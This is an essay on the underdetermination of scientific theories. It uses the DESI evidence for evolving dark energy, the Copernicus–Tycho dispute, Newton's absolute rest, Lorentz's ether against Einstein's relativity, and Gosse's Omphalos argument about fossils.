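The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a four-metre telescope in Arizona, records the spectra of 5,000 objects at a time. In its first three years it measured the redshifts of more than 30 million galaxies and quasars (very bright centres of distant galaxies). Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, used about 14 million of these objects.

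Pressure waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million light years apart, after allowing for the expansion since then. Astronomers looked for this separation because it can be used as a ruler. It looks smaller when it is farther away, so its apparent size at each redshift gives the distance to the galaxies.

Constant dark energy fits DESI's distances, the microwave background and the supernovae well when each is taken alone, but each requires a different amount of matter. DESI's data imply that matter makes up 29.8% of the universe's energy, the microwave background implies 31.7%, and the supernovae also favour a higher value than DESI's. A model in which dark energy changes can fit all three with the same amount of matter.

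Abdul Karim and colleagues measured the preference for changing dark energy in standard deviations. They compared how well the two theories fit the data, then calculated how often changing dark energy would fit better by at least that much if dark energy were constant. For DESI and the microwave background together, this would happen about 1 time in 500, which is 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernovae gives 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which of three collections one uses. A result of 4.2 corresponds to about 1 time in 36,000. Physicists usually ask for 5 standard deviations, or a chance of less than one in a million, before they announce a discovery.

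### From standard deviations to Bayes factors

Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations of surveys. The table lists them beside DESI's results. The third column shows how much more probable the rival makes the data with the best-fitting values of w₀ and wₐ.

| Data | DESI's preference for change | Rival at its best fit | Bayes factor |
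|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 | 10 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 | 520 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| Both, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 | 210 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| Both, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8 | 6,000 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| Both, with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2 | 36,000 to 1 | 28 to 1 for changing |

For the DESI data alone, the best-fitting values of w₀ and wₐ make the data 10 times as probable as constant dark energy does. But nobody proposed those values in advance. Ong and colleagues gave equal prior probability to every w₀ from −3 to 1 and every wₐ from −3 to 2, the same ranges DESI used. The Bayes factor averages over all these combinations, most of which fit badly. This averaging divides the rival's advantage by about 45, which turns 10 to 1 in its favour into 4.3 to 1 against it.

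The two methods measure different things. The standard deviations show how surprising the data would be if dark energy were constant, but not how surprising the data would be if it were changing in some unknown way. The same data can be surprising under both theories. Statisticians call this kind of disagreement between methods the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and have argued about it for over 70 years.

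The result depends heavily on the ranges. If someone had a good reason to consider only a quarter of the combinations, and these included all the ones that fit well, the average would be about four times as high. The result for DESI and the microwave background, 1.8 to 1 in favor of constant dark energy, would then become 2.3 to 1 in favor of changing dark energy. Abdul Karim and colleagues say that other ranges would also be justifiable. Ong and colleagues see the dependence on the ranges as a useful safeguard, because stronger data are then needed to favor a vague rival. That is a good reason for caution about announcing a discovery, but it doesn't show that these ranges are the right ones.

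Part of the gap may also come from the data. Gravity bends the microwave background on its way to us, and measurements of this bending account for a sizeable part of DESI's 3.1. DESI's team used newer measurements than Ong and colleagues did. The two teams' figures imply a penalty of about 190 without the bending measurements and about 900 with them. These measurements hardly narrow the estimates of w₀ and wₐ, so a penalty for wide ranges shouldn't grow that much. In a shorter paper, *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025) wrote that the discrepancy was too large to attribute to philosophical differences between the methods.

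Akaike's criterion is more favorable to the rival. For DESI and the microwave background, the rival lowers the misfit by 12.5 points and incurs a 4-point penalty for its two extra parameters, so it would score better by 8.5 points. Abdul Karim and colleagues used a related criterion and got 8.7, which is a strong preference by a common rule of thumb. Someone who wants to predict the next survey's distances therefore has a better case for using the rival than someone who wants to know whether dark energy really changes.

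### Recalibrating the supernovae

The strongest result in the table depends on the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae. That collection has 1,635 distant supernovae from the survey itself and 194 nearby ones from older programmes that used other telescopes. The evidence that dark energy changes comes mainly from comparing the nearby supernovae with the distant ones. Relative to the collection as a whole, the nearby ones looked about 3% fainter than expected. In the Pantheon+ collection, the difference was only about 1%.

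This is a current example of Duhem's problem. The failed prediction depended on both constant dark energy and assumptions about how to compare brightnesses across telescopes, so either could be wrong.

In 2025, astronomers recalibrated the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae using more reference stars and a more flexible calibration model. When Ong and colleagues repeated their calculation with the recalibrated data, the Bayes factor changed from 28:1 in favor of changing dark energy to 1.3:1 in favor of constant dark energy. *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification* (2026) came out before its authors could rerun their analysis, but they also expected a slight preference for constant dark energy and called claims based on the old calibration premature.

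Another test is to leave out the nearby supernovae. According to *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), this makes the Bayesian evidence inconclusive. This result is weaker evidence of a calibration problem, because omitting informative data would weaken the case for change even if the data were good. Abdul Karim and colleagues had found that without the nearby supernovae, the best-fit values of w₀ and wₐ stayed far from those for constant dark energy but became much less certain.

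Recalibrating the supernovae doesn't affect the 3.1-standard-deviation evidence against constant dark energy from DESI and the microwave background, which involves no supernovae. Abdul Karim and colleagues also considered an error in DESI's own distances. Shifting them all by 1.5% could reduce the disagreement with the microwave background, but an error that large would be 6 to 10 times what their checks allow. They thought the least contrived way to keep dark energy constant was to set the supernovae aside and treat the remaining 3.1 standard deviations as a fluke.

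Without the old calibration, the Bayes factors for DESI, the microwave background and supernovae range from 5.5 to 1 for constant dark energy to 3.9 to 1 for changing dark energy. None of these is strong evidence, so a person's prior makes a large difference. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy would have moved to nearly 3 to 1 against it with the old calibration, and back to about 13 to 1 in favour with the new one. Constant dark energy is still a reasonable default, but mostly because people's priors already favoured it. This underdetermination may well be temporary, since surveys now under way should produce large collections of supernovae measured in the same way with a single telescope.

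### Different physics behind the same expansion

If future surveys show that dark energy changes, they would give us better values of w₀ and wₐ, but these numbers describe only how its density changes, not what it is.

The simplest physical proposal, quintessence, is a field that fills space and has a single value at each point. The value changes over time like a ball rolling slowly down a hill, where the height of the hill is the field's energy. Physicists can write down any number of shapes for the hill. But w has stayed close to −1, so the ball would have rolled only a short way, and we would have seen only a small part of the hill.

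Here are two hills, with x for the distance from the top:

V₁ = 1 − x²/4

V₂ = (1 + cos x)/2

At x = 0.3, the two hills have heights of 0.9775 and 0.9777. At x = 3, their heights are −1.25 and 0.005. The first hill keeps falling past zero, while the second levels out and rises again. Wolf and Read discuss models of both types. In the first type the universe eventually collapses, while in the second the acceleration simply ends. Both can match the expansion we have seen so far.

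Cosmologists had hoped that different types of quintessence would occupy small, separate regions of the plot of w₀ against wₐ, so that measuring the two numbers would identify a model. *Underdetermination of dark energy* (2023), by William Wolf and Pedro Ferreira, shows that even a very simple hill-shaped potential can cover much of the region that the data still allow. Adjusting its steepness and the field's starting point lets it imitate many other models. Wolf and Ferreira conclude that finding a unique model is almost certainly impossible.

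Even finding that w₀ is very close to −1 and wₐ very close to 0 wouldn't show that dark energy is constant, because a field with a flat enough potential hardly changes. Measurements could rule out constant dark energy, but they could never rule out every kind that changes very slowly. Similarly, measurements could show that a particle has mass, but they could never rule out every very small mass.

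Ferreira and colleagues compare cosmology to Einstein's work on Brownian motion, the jiggling of pollen grains in water. In 1905 Einstein showed how to calculate the size of water molecules from how far the grains travel. But watching pollen could not have revealed what is inside an atom. Physicists learned that largely from spectra, which contain many precise lines for each substance. Nobody knows of comparable data for dark energy. A new force between ordinary objects could provide such data, but only some models predict this force, and experiments have found no sign of it.

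This underdetermination is permanent in Wolf and Read's sense, but an observation could in principle distinguish the two hills above, because anyone around in the distant future would notice the universe collapsing. The claim that we can't tell them apart is a well-supported forecast about what people will be able to measure, which is weaker than a proof that two theories agree about every possible observation.

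They suggest responding by believing only what the models share. Near the top, almost any smooth hill has the form

V = V₀ ± ½m²φ²

where φ is the value of the field, V₀ is the height at the top and m² sets how sharply the hill curves. This "common core" survives even if physicists find a fatal flaw in one of the full models. It doesn't postulate fewer things than they do, since each has one field, but its equations are much easier to solve. Wolf and Read compare using it to describing water as a fluid without mentioning molecules.

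That works as long as one stays silent about the rest of the hill. With a minus sign, the formula describes a hill that goes down forever, so believing it for *all* values of φ would mean predicting that the universe will collapse. The data give no reason to believe that, so Sober's distinction between silence and denial matters here too.

A simple quintessence field can't have w below −1, but DESI's best fits have w below −1 in the past. Abdul Karim and colleagues report that models which keep w above −1 fit somewhat better than constant dark energy, but not as well as models in which w₀ and wₐ can take any value. If w really was below −1, simple quintessence models are wrong. Physicists would then turn to models with several fields or a different theory of gravity. Those have more adjustable parts, so Wolf and Read expect even more of them to fit.

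### Rivals nobody has thought of

All these comparisons are between theories that somebody has proposed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that the more serious rivals may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

Kyle Stanford's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is an induction from the history of science. Physicists went from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the theory that came next, but no one had thought of it yet. Stanford finds the same pattern in many other fields, and infers that there are probably unknown theories now that fit our evidence as well as our best theories do. His argument requires only that the evidence so far doesn't separate these theories from ours and that new rivals of this kind keep turning up, not that they are empirically equivalent to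 ours.

The main reply is that a rival has to exist before it can threaten the accepted theory. Philip Kitcher wrote, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". He was answering people who worried that every theory *might* have an empirically equivalent rival. His reply is strong against them, because one can say "there might be another theory" about anything. It is less effective against Kyle Stanford, who offers a track record as evidence that such rivals exist. If a company's last five forecasts all left out what went wrong, its managers should worry about the sixth, even if they can't name what it leaves out.

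It is less clear how far the track record applies to dark energy. Its discovery surprised most cosmologists, but Einstein had already put a cosmological constant into his equations in 1917. So the theory they adopted was already available, although physicists may still lack the right account of what dark energy is.

A Bayes factor can't settle the matter, because it compares only the theories it is given. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1/2 to dark energy being something nobody has thought of, and divides the rest between constant and changing dark energy at 1.8 to 1. Constant dark energy then has a probability of 32% and changing dark energy 18%, so constant dark energy is probably false even though it is more probable than its named rival. Nobody can calculate how the 1/2 should change as data come in, because nobody can derive the probability of a measurement from a theory that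 hasn't been thought of yet. Kitcher's demand therefore makes good sense as advice about which theories to test, even for someone who thinks none of them is likely to be true.

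## Planets, absolute rest and the ether

In the late 1500s, astronomers had two systems of the planets that gave exactly the same distances and directions between the Earth, the Sun and the planets. In the system Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In the system the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published in 1588, the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and the other planets circle the Sun.

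Copernicus and Tycho disagreed about what is really moving. The same question came up again in Newton's mechanics and then in the physics of light. Observations eventually decided between Copernicus and Tycho, but in the later disputes most physicists concluded that there was no fact about what is really moving.

### Copernicus and Tycho

Put the Sun at the centre of a map. Let e be the Earth's position on it at some moment, and p the position of Mars. To turn Copernicus's system into Tycho's, subtract e from everything:

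| | Copernicus | Tycho |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | −e |
| Earth | e | 0 |
| Mars | p | p − e |

The arrow from the Earth to Mars is p − e in both columns, and the arrow from the Sun to Mars is p in both. For example, if Copernicus's map has the Earth at (1, 0) and Mars at (0, 1.5), Tycho's has the Earth at (0, 0), the Sun at (−1, 0) and Mars at (−1, 1.5). On both maps, Mars is 1.8 units from the Earth in the same direction. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. This refuted Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth, but not Tycho's, which predicts the same phases as Copernicus's.

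Each side could accuse the other of extravagance. Copernicans said that if the Earth turns once a day, the whole sky doesn't have to circle it daily, and that in their system the planets all circle a single body. Tycho objected to the amount of empty space that a moving Earth requires. If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year (parallax). Tycho could measure positions to about an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) and saw no shift, so the stars would have to be at least 3,400 times as far away as the Sun. Saturn, the farthest planet then known, is less than 10 times as far. He also thought bright stars looked about two arcminutes wide, which at that distance would make them as wide as the Earth's whole orbit. Nobody had a way to weigh Copernicus's fewer motions against Tycho's smaller universe.

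The writer Arthur Koestler counted 48 circles in Copernicus's finished system, compared with 40 for a version of Ptolemy's system from the century before. People often say that Copernicus's system was simpler because it used fewer circles, and he did boast of needing only 34, but that was in an early sketch. Ptolemy had let planets speed up and slow down along their circles. Copernicus insisted on steady circular motion, so he had to add small circles to reproduce the changes in speed.

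The real simplification in Copernicus's system is that it needs fewer independent assumptions. In Ptolemy's system, each of the five planets has a circle that turns in step with the Sun, for no apparent reason. In Copernicus's system, the Earth's motion explains all five of these motions. This is a good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy, but Tycho's system has the same advantage, because its planets orbit the Sun as the Sun circles the Earth each year.

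According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Cardinal Bellarmine recommended treating Copernicus's system as a useful tool for predicting observations, whereas Galileo held that the planets really orbit the Sun. Bellarmine's caution was reasonable for anyone choosing between Copernicus and Tycho on planetary positions alone.

Evidence that the Earth moves eventually came from observations of the stars, after observations of the planets had failed to provide it. In the 1720s, the English astronomer James Bradley looked for parallax and found a different effect. Over a year, stars shifted by about 20 arcseconds to either side (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute), but three months out of step with what parallax would produce. Bradley realized that a telescope on a moving Earth has to tilt slightly forward to catch starlight, like an umbrella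 carried through vertical rain. The angle in radians is the Earth's speed (30 km/s) divided by the speed of light (300,000 km/s), which is about 20.6 arcseconds. This effect, called aberration, is the same size for near and distant stars. In 1838, the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni as about 0.31 arcseconds, nearly 200 times too small for Tycho to have seen.

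By then almost no astronomers still needed convincing. *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism* (Alai, 2019) says that the Copernican system essentially won when it became clear that no other system was compatible with Newton's dynamics. Subtracting e leaves distances unchanged but changes accelerations, because the Earth's motion keeps changing direction. On Tycho's map, every planet and star has an extra acceleration of about 6 millimetres per second per second, which reverses direction every six months, and no body causes it.

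Duhem would have pointed out that a follower of Tycho could still repair the system. If the stars, and the light on its way from them, share the Sun's yearly motion, then the system predicts parallax and aberration correctly. Alai grants that one could even build a system without a central Sun that agrees with everything seen from spacecraft. But a repair that works perfectly only subtracts the Earth's motion, e, from everything in modern astronomy, so it describes the modern system as seen from the Earth, with an unexplained acceleration added.

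### Newton's absolute rest

Adding a *steady* motion to everything doesn't change the accelerations. Suppose we give every body in the universe the same extra velocity u, which never changes. If the first body was at x₁ at time t, it is now at x₁ + ut, and the second body is at x₂ + ut. Then:

- relative positions are unchanged, because (x₁ + ut) − (x₂ + ut) = x₁ − x₂;
- relative velocities are unchanged, because (v₁ + u) − (v₂ + u) = v₁ − v₂;
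- accelerations are unchanged, because acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and u never changes.

In Newton's theory, the gravity between two bodies depends only on their masses and relative position, so every force is unchanged too. Force still equals mass times acceleration for every body, so no experiment governed by Newton's laws can reveal u.

Newton knew this, but he also believed in an unchanging absolute space in which every body is either at rest or moving. Van Fraassen built his best-known argument on this combination, and Acuña quotes his version in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*. In the argument, TN is Newton's theory, and TN(v) is TN plus the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity has the constant absolute velocity v. Newton believed TN(0). But if TN(0) makes the right predictions, so does TN(v) for every other v, so there are infinitely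 many empirically equivalent theories.

Counting bits doesn't show what is at absolute rest. The 0 in TN(0) takes fewer bits to write down than 217.3 kilometres per second, but a rival theory can assign 0 velocity to something other than the solar system. The solar system moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the cosmic microwave background, so someone who says that the background radiation is at rest also has a 0 in their theory, and disagrees with Newton about the solar system's velocity by that amount.

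Van Fraassen concluded that someone who wants the true theory has to believe one of the versions without any evidence about which is true. He avoids this by believing only that Newton's theory is right about everything observable, which all the versions agree on. Critics reply that this belief also goes beyond the evidence, because it covers future observations as well as past ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen accepts that risk because this is the least anyone can believe and still make full use of the theory. His policy is consistent, but it doesn't help us reject the theory that the sun will turn into cake tomorrow, since someone could also believe that theory is right about everything observable.

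The more popular response is to remove absolute velocity from the theory. Newton included it because rotation has visible effects. When a bucket of water spins, the water climbs the sides, even if nothing nearby moves relative to the water. Newton thought the water must be accelerating relative to something, and concluded that absolute space exists.

Acuña explains how physicists later kept absolute acceleration without absolute velocity. Suppose a car goes from 0 to 30 metres per second in 10 seconds, as measured from the road. Measured from a train moving steadily at 20 metres per second in the same direction, the car's velocity goes from −20 to 10. The two measurements of velocity differ at every moment, but both change by 30 metres per second, so the acceleration is 3 metres per second per second in each case. Every steadily moving observer gets the same result. "Neo-Newtonian" space-time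 keeps the fact of whether a body is accelerating, but drops any fact about whether a place today is the same place as one yesterday. Absolute velocity has no meaning unless places can be identified over time, so van Fraassen's infinitely many theories become one.

Removing v makes the theory simpler, but Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian penalty don't apply to v, just as they didn't apply to the number of undetectable particles around an instrument. The argument for removing v has to be that a theory shouldn't contain structure that doesn't affect its predictions.

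Sober distinguishes silence from denial. Staying silent about the value of v requires no argument, but adopting neo-Newtonian space-time means denying that v exists, and that does require one. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, supports the denial by pointing out that all steady motions enter the predictions symmetrically. Since nothing favors any of them, physicists usually take absolute rest to be a fiction rather than an unknowable truth.

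That is plausible, but it isn't a proof, since some facts could be undetectable. Removing the undetectable part also isn't always this easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general guarantee that one can rewrite a theory to keep what its versions share and drop the rest.

The philosopher John Earman thought van Fraassen's rival theories were too alike to be very interesting, because they all have the same kind of space and the same kinds of thing in it. He preferred the example of a theory from the 1920s in which gravity isn't a force. Instead, space-time is curved, and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths through it. Their orbits are exactly those that Newton's theory predicts. Norton thinks the same treatment works for this example, because Newton's version has a background of unaccelerated motions that the curved version lacks, and physicists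 now usually regard that background as superfluous.

### Lorentz's ether and Einstein's relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists had good reason to expect that they could use light to detect absolute rest. They thought light was a wave in a medium called the ether, as sound is a wave in air, and that it travelled at a fixed speed c relative to that medium. An observer moving through the ether should then find that light travels at different speeds in different directions. In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference by sending light back and forth along two arms at right angles, and found no difference of the expected size.

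The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained this while keeping the ether. In his theory, a body moving through the ether at speed v shrinks in its direction of motion to √(1 − v²/c²) times its length at rest, and its clocks slow by the same factor. He had calculated how motion through the ether changes electrical forces, and he assumed that the forces holding solid bodies together change in the same way.

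Suppose a laboratory moves through the ether at 60% of the speed of light, so that the factor is 0.8. It has two arms, each one light-second long when at rest (a light-second is the distance light travels in a second). Light goes to the end of each arm and back:

| | Arm along the motion | Arm across the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Time if nothing shrinks | 3.125 s | 2.5 s |
| Time if the arm along the motion shrinks to 0.8 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
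| Time shown by a clock running at 0.8 of its normal rate | 2 s | 2 s |

Because the arm shrinks, the two times are equal, and the slow clock records both as two seconds. A measuring rod shrinks along with the arm, so people in the laboratory still measure the arm as one light-second long. They conclude that light travelled two light-seconds in two seconds, as it would if they were at rest.

With the ether, the outward trip along the motion still takes 2 seconds and the return 0.5. But to time one trip alone, people need synchronized clocks at both ends of the arm. If they synchronize them with light signals, they normally assume that the signal takes equally long each way. If they set the clocks side by side and slowly carry one to the other end, motion affects the carried clock in a way that gives the same setting. So people can't detect the difference with either method, whatever the arm's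 speed through the ether, as long as it is below that of light.

Einstein's theory of special relativity, published in 1905, assumes that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers and that light travels at the same speed for all of them, however its source moves. For people in the laboratory, the arms are one light-second long and light takes 2 seconds to go there and back, so the result needs no further explanation. The shrinking and slowing follow from the assumptions for anyone who watches the laboratory go past, and no observer is the one who is really at rest.

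Both theories use the same equations to convert one observer's measurements into another's, so their predictions agree. For them to agree in every possible experiment, Lorentz's rule has to apply to all forces, not just electrical ones. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) reports that Lorentz accepted the mathematics of relativity but maintained until his death in 1928 that there is a state of rest, even if nobody can find it.

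### Why physicists dropped the ether

Aguilar Sandoval reports that leading German physicists, including Max Planck and Arnold Sommerfeld, agreed on special relativity by 1911, but historians and philosophers still dispute why. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* attributes their agreement to parsimony, conceptual economy and explanatory power. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had worked out much of the same mathematics, thought that physicists had merely found Einstein's conventions more convenient.

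Parsimony favours Einstein's theory because it does without an undetectable state of rest. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) tries to quantify this advantage and gets prior odds of about 2.7 to 1 for relativity, a probability of only 73%. The result depends on setting a constant in the formula to 1. Few physicists would accept such weak odds, so most either have a much stronger preference for parsimony or have other reasons for favouring relativity.

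One of those reasons is explanatory. In Lorentz's theory, it is a coincidence that every force changes with motion in exactly the way needed to hide the ether. The historian Michel Janssen argues that in Einstein's theory, all these changes have a common origin in the structure of space and time. A teacher who gets the same unusual wrong answer from several students suspects one source, and Janssen thinks that physicists had a similar reason to prefer Einstein's theory.

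The weight of the coincidence depends on what Lorentz's theory includes. Suppose someone in 1905 believed in the ether but gave any newly discovered force a 50% chance of following Lorentz's rule. Physicists later discovered two nuclear forces, and both follow it. Einstein's theory required this, so the discoveries favour his theory by 4 to 1. But someone who assumed from the start that every force follows the rule would have made the same predictions as Einstein, so for them the Bayes factor is 1. That person has in effect adopted Einstein's first assumption and added a state of rest to it.

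Special relativity also turned out to be more fruitful. Einstein built general relativity, his theory of gravity, on it, and physicists later built their theories of particles on it. This is a reason to prefer Einstein's theory now, but it can't explain why German physicists had already agreed by 1911, because general relativity dates from 1915.

Evidence may also have refuted Lorentz's theory after all. Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, argues that simplicity and similar virtues aren't enough for an objective choice, but that evidence can decide between the two theories even though they make the same predictions. Alai describes a version of this argument by Acuña and the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks. Lorentz's ether was part of a larger theory of electrons, which physicists abandoned around 1911 because it conflicted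 with the new quantum physics. This is a good reason to reject Lorentz's whole theory as he left it, but a weaker reason to reject absolute rest, since one can add an undetectable state of rest to quantum physics as easily as to other theories.

### Can the equivalence end?

Laudan and Leplin replied to van Fraassen that empirically equivalent theories may not stay equivalent, because instruments and auxiliary assumptions change. The dispute between Copernicus and Tycho is a good example. Astronomers with better telescopes detected aberration and parallax. They also learned that the apparent widths of stars come from blurring in the eye and the air, which removed one of Tycho's objections.

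For absolute rest, their reply works better than one might expect. The derivation above proves that no *Newtonian* experiment can reveal a steady motion shared by everything. But when physicists combined Newton's mechanics with the ether theory of light, different values of v gave different predictions, which Michelson and Morley tested. If they had found the expected difference, the underdetermination in van Fraassen's standard example would have been temporary rather than permanent.

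Lorentz's and Einstein's theories are harder to tell apart by evidence, because Lorentz's completed theory implies that nothing can reveal the state of absolute rest. If physicists found a signal that always travelled at twice the speed of light relative to one particular state of motion, that state would be a natural candidate for absolute rest. The discovery would refute both theories as they stand, but it would fit better with Lorentz's view that absolute rest exists.

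The philosopher André Kukla replied to Laudan and Leplin that the problem remains even if new evidence breaks every particular tie, because someone can always construct another rival. One of his recipes is to take any theory T and form the rival "everything observable is as T predicts, but T is false".

Kukla is right that one can always construct a rival to a theory T that makes the same predictions, but his recipe shows how easy this is. Norton objects that we have to use T's unobservable parts to work out the rival's predictions, even though those parts don't exist according to the rival. Absolute rest is different, because nobody needs it to predict anything. Norton also thinks that a world that looks as if T is true supports T more than T's denial. That seems right in most cases, but if T and its rival give every observation the same probability, the extra support for T has to come from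 the priors.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that a theory can gain support from evidence it doesn't predict. Alai gives an example from Acuña and Dieks. Special relativity alone doesn't predict Mercury's exact orbit or how much the Sun bends starlight, but general relativity does. Those observations support general relativity, which supports special relativity. Lorentz's theory has no successor to support it in this way.

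As Tulodziecki notes, the philosopher Samir Okasha objected that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning relies on principles that can't all be true together. Those principles let support pass between statements so freely that anything supports anything. For example, "it rained" would support "it rained and the Moon is made of cheese", which entails it, and would therefore also support "the Moon is made of cheese". Alai responds that evidence supports only what is strictly needed to entail it. Starlight then supports general relativity, but not general relativity with a hidden state of rest. This blocks the inference about the Moon, but it makes a preference for fewer assumptions part of the definition of support, so anyone who doubts that preference will also doubt the definition.

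Working with probabilities can avoid the problem. Suppose someone thinks general relativity has a 10% chance of being true if Einstein was right about special relativity, and a 1% chance if Lorentz was. If they expect Mercury's observed orbit only if general relativity is true, the observation favours Einstein by a Bayes factor of 10. For this person, the two theories were never strictly empirically equivalent, because the probability of what astronomers would see depended on which theory was true. But someone who thinks general relativity with a hidden state of rest was just as likely if Lorentz was right gets a Bayes factor of 1, so the observation favours neither theory.

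Acuña and Dieks (2013) conclude in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice* that Laudan and Leplin showed only that science has tools that *may* lead out of an impasse, not that the problem of underdetermination is a mistake. The three disputes fit this moderate conclusion better than they fit either side's more general claims.

### One theory in two wordings

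Norton has a different reason not to worry about such examples. To prove that two theories make the same predictions, one needs a manageable description of what each predicts, and normally only the theory's own structure provides this. So a short proof is likely to work only if the two structures are very similar. Either each theory can be converted into the other without loss, as with two early versions of quantum mechanics, or one has extra structure that plays no part in the predictions. In both cases, Norton says, we can't rule out that they are the same theory worded differently. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, call this the "identical rivals" response.

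Norton's argument fits Newton's absolute rest well, since the proof of equivalence took three lines and the only difference was u. For Copernicus and Tycho, it applies only to the relative positions of the Sun and planets. Tycho's claim that the stars don't share the Sun's yearly motion was a real disagreement with Copernicus, which Bradley and Bessel could test.

Quine proposed a general test for when two wordings express the same theory. They do if we can turn one into the other by reinterpreting its predicates, as Magnus explains in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*. Quine's simplest example swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new textbooks say that electrons are made of atoms, which sounds absurd, but they describe the same world as the old ones. Magnus objects that the test mishandles important cases.

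For instance, suppose a coin landed and then melted before anyone saw it. "It landed heads" and "it landed tails" predict the same observations, and swapping the two words turns one theory into the other, yet they obviously disagree about what happened. Reinterpreting "at rest" as "moving north at 5 kilometres per second" turns one of van Fraassen's theories into another, so they too pass Quine's test. Many people find it much easier to believe that these theories don't really disagree, probably because we know what "heads" means from other coins, whereas nobody has ever been able to show that any particular body is absolutely at rest.

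Poincaré's example of a flat, disc-shaped world lies in between. The disc is hottest in the middle and coldest at the edge, and everything in it, including the inhabitants and their measuring rods, shrinks by the same proportion as it cools. More of the shrunken rods fit round a large circle than expected, so the inhabitants measure its circumference as more than 2π times its radius. They can say that space is curved, or that it is flat and something distorts their rods. Quine counted such alternatives as one theory in two wordings. Poincaré thought the choice was a convention, and predicted that people would always keep flat, Euclidean geometry because it is the simplest. But physicists gave it up when they adopted general relativity, in which the geometry is more complicated but no distorting force is needed.

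*Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical* applies the same idea to the ether. *Does special relativity theory tell us anything new about space and time?* explains that the two theories use words like "length" for different quantities. In the laboratory example, Lorentz says the arm is 0.8 light-seconds long, meaning its length as measured by rods at rest in the ether. Einstein says it is 1 light-second long for the people inside, meaning its length as measured by rods moving with it. They would agree about both measurements. Translating between the two meanings removes the disagreement about lengths, but it leaves out Lorentz's belief that one of the two sets of rods is *really* at rest.

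Norton would also leave out the ether's state of rest. He says one gets from Lorentz's theory to Einstein's by discarding it and taking the measurements made with shrunken rods and slowed clocks as the true ones. He admits that nothing forces anyone to do this, and that Lorentz could consistently refuse. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, argues that the case is a counterexample to Norton's view, because the ether isn't surplus in Lorentz's theory. Moving through it makes rods shrink and clocks slow down. Without the ether, something else must explain these effects, and Einstein's account of space and time is a different explanation rather than Lorentz's explanation with a part removed.

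Bradley's point seems right about the theory Lorentz actually held. If so, the ether is more like the melted coin than the swapped words, because the two theories differ on why something happens. Someone who thinks rods can't shrink without a physical cause therefore has a reason to keep the ether, but must accept a cause whose effects never show which way anyone is moving through the ether.

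## Planted fossils, a cake inside the Sun and deceived brains

Someone can accept every fossil that palaeontologists have dug up and still deny that dinosaurs existed, by saying that the Devil made the bones and buried them. If his imitations are good enough, no future dig will expose them. Lorentz's ether also turned out to be undetectable, but he proposed it as serious physics, whereas the Devil theory is designed to be undetectable.

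### Fossils that the Devil buried

The English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse published a more pious version in *Omphalos* (1857). The title is Greek for "navel", after the old question of whether Adam, who had no mother, had one. Gosse thought he did. He argued that living things go through cycles, from hen to egg to hen, so a creator has to start each one somewhere in its cycle, and it will show signs of earlier stages that never took place. A full-grown tree created this morning would have rings. Gosse thought that God had likewise created the Earth with fossils already in the rocks. He denied that this made God a deceiver, since nobody would call the tree's rings a trick. His friend Charles Kingsley, a clergyman and novelist, answered that he could not believe God had written an enormous lie on the rocks. Gosse's argument is also weaker for fossils than for trees, because a tree may need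 its rings to function, but the Earth would function without the bones of animals that never lived.

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science*, uses the Devil to ask how anyone can reject a theory that no test could separate from the accepted one. He thinks four common replies fail:

- Palaeontology predicts better. It implies, for instance, that plesiosaurs, which swam, will turn up in places that used to be under water. But a Devil who wants to fool palaeontologists would bury them there too.
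- Science doesn't deal with hoaxes. In fact it does. Piltdown Man, a supposed human ancestor from an English gravel pit, was a fake, and scientists exposed it by testing the bones.
- Science can't consider the supernatural. In that case, replace the Devil with an alien.
- The Devil theory is unfalsifiable. But if no test separates it from palaeontology, this counts equally against palaeontology. (A fossil rabbit among the earliest animals would embarrass both.)

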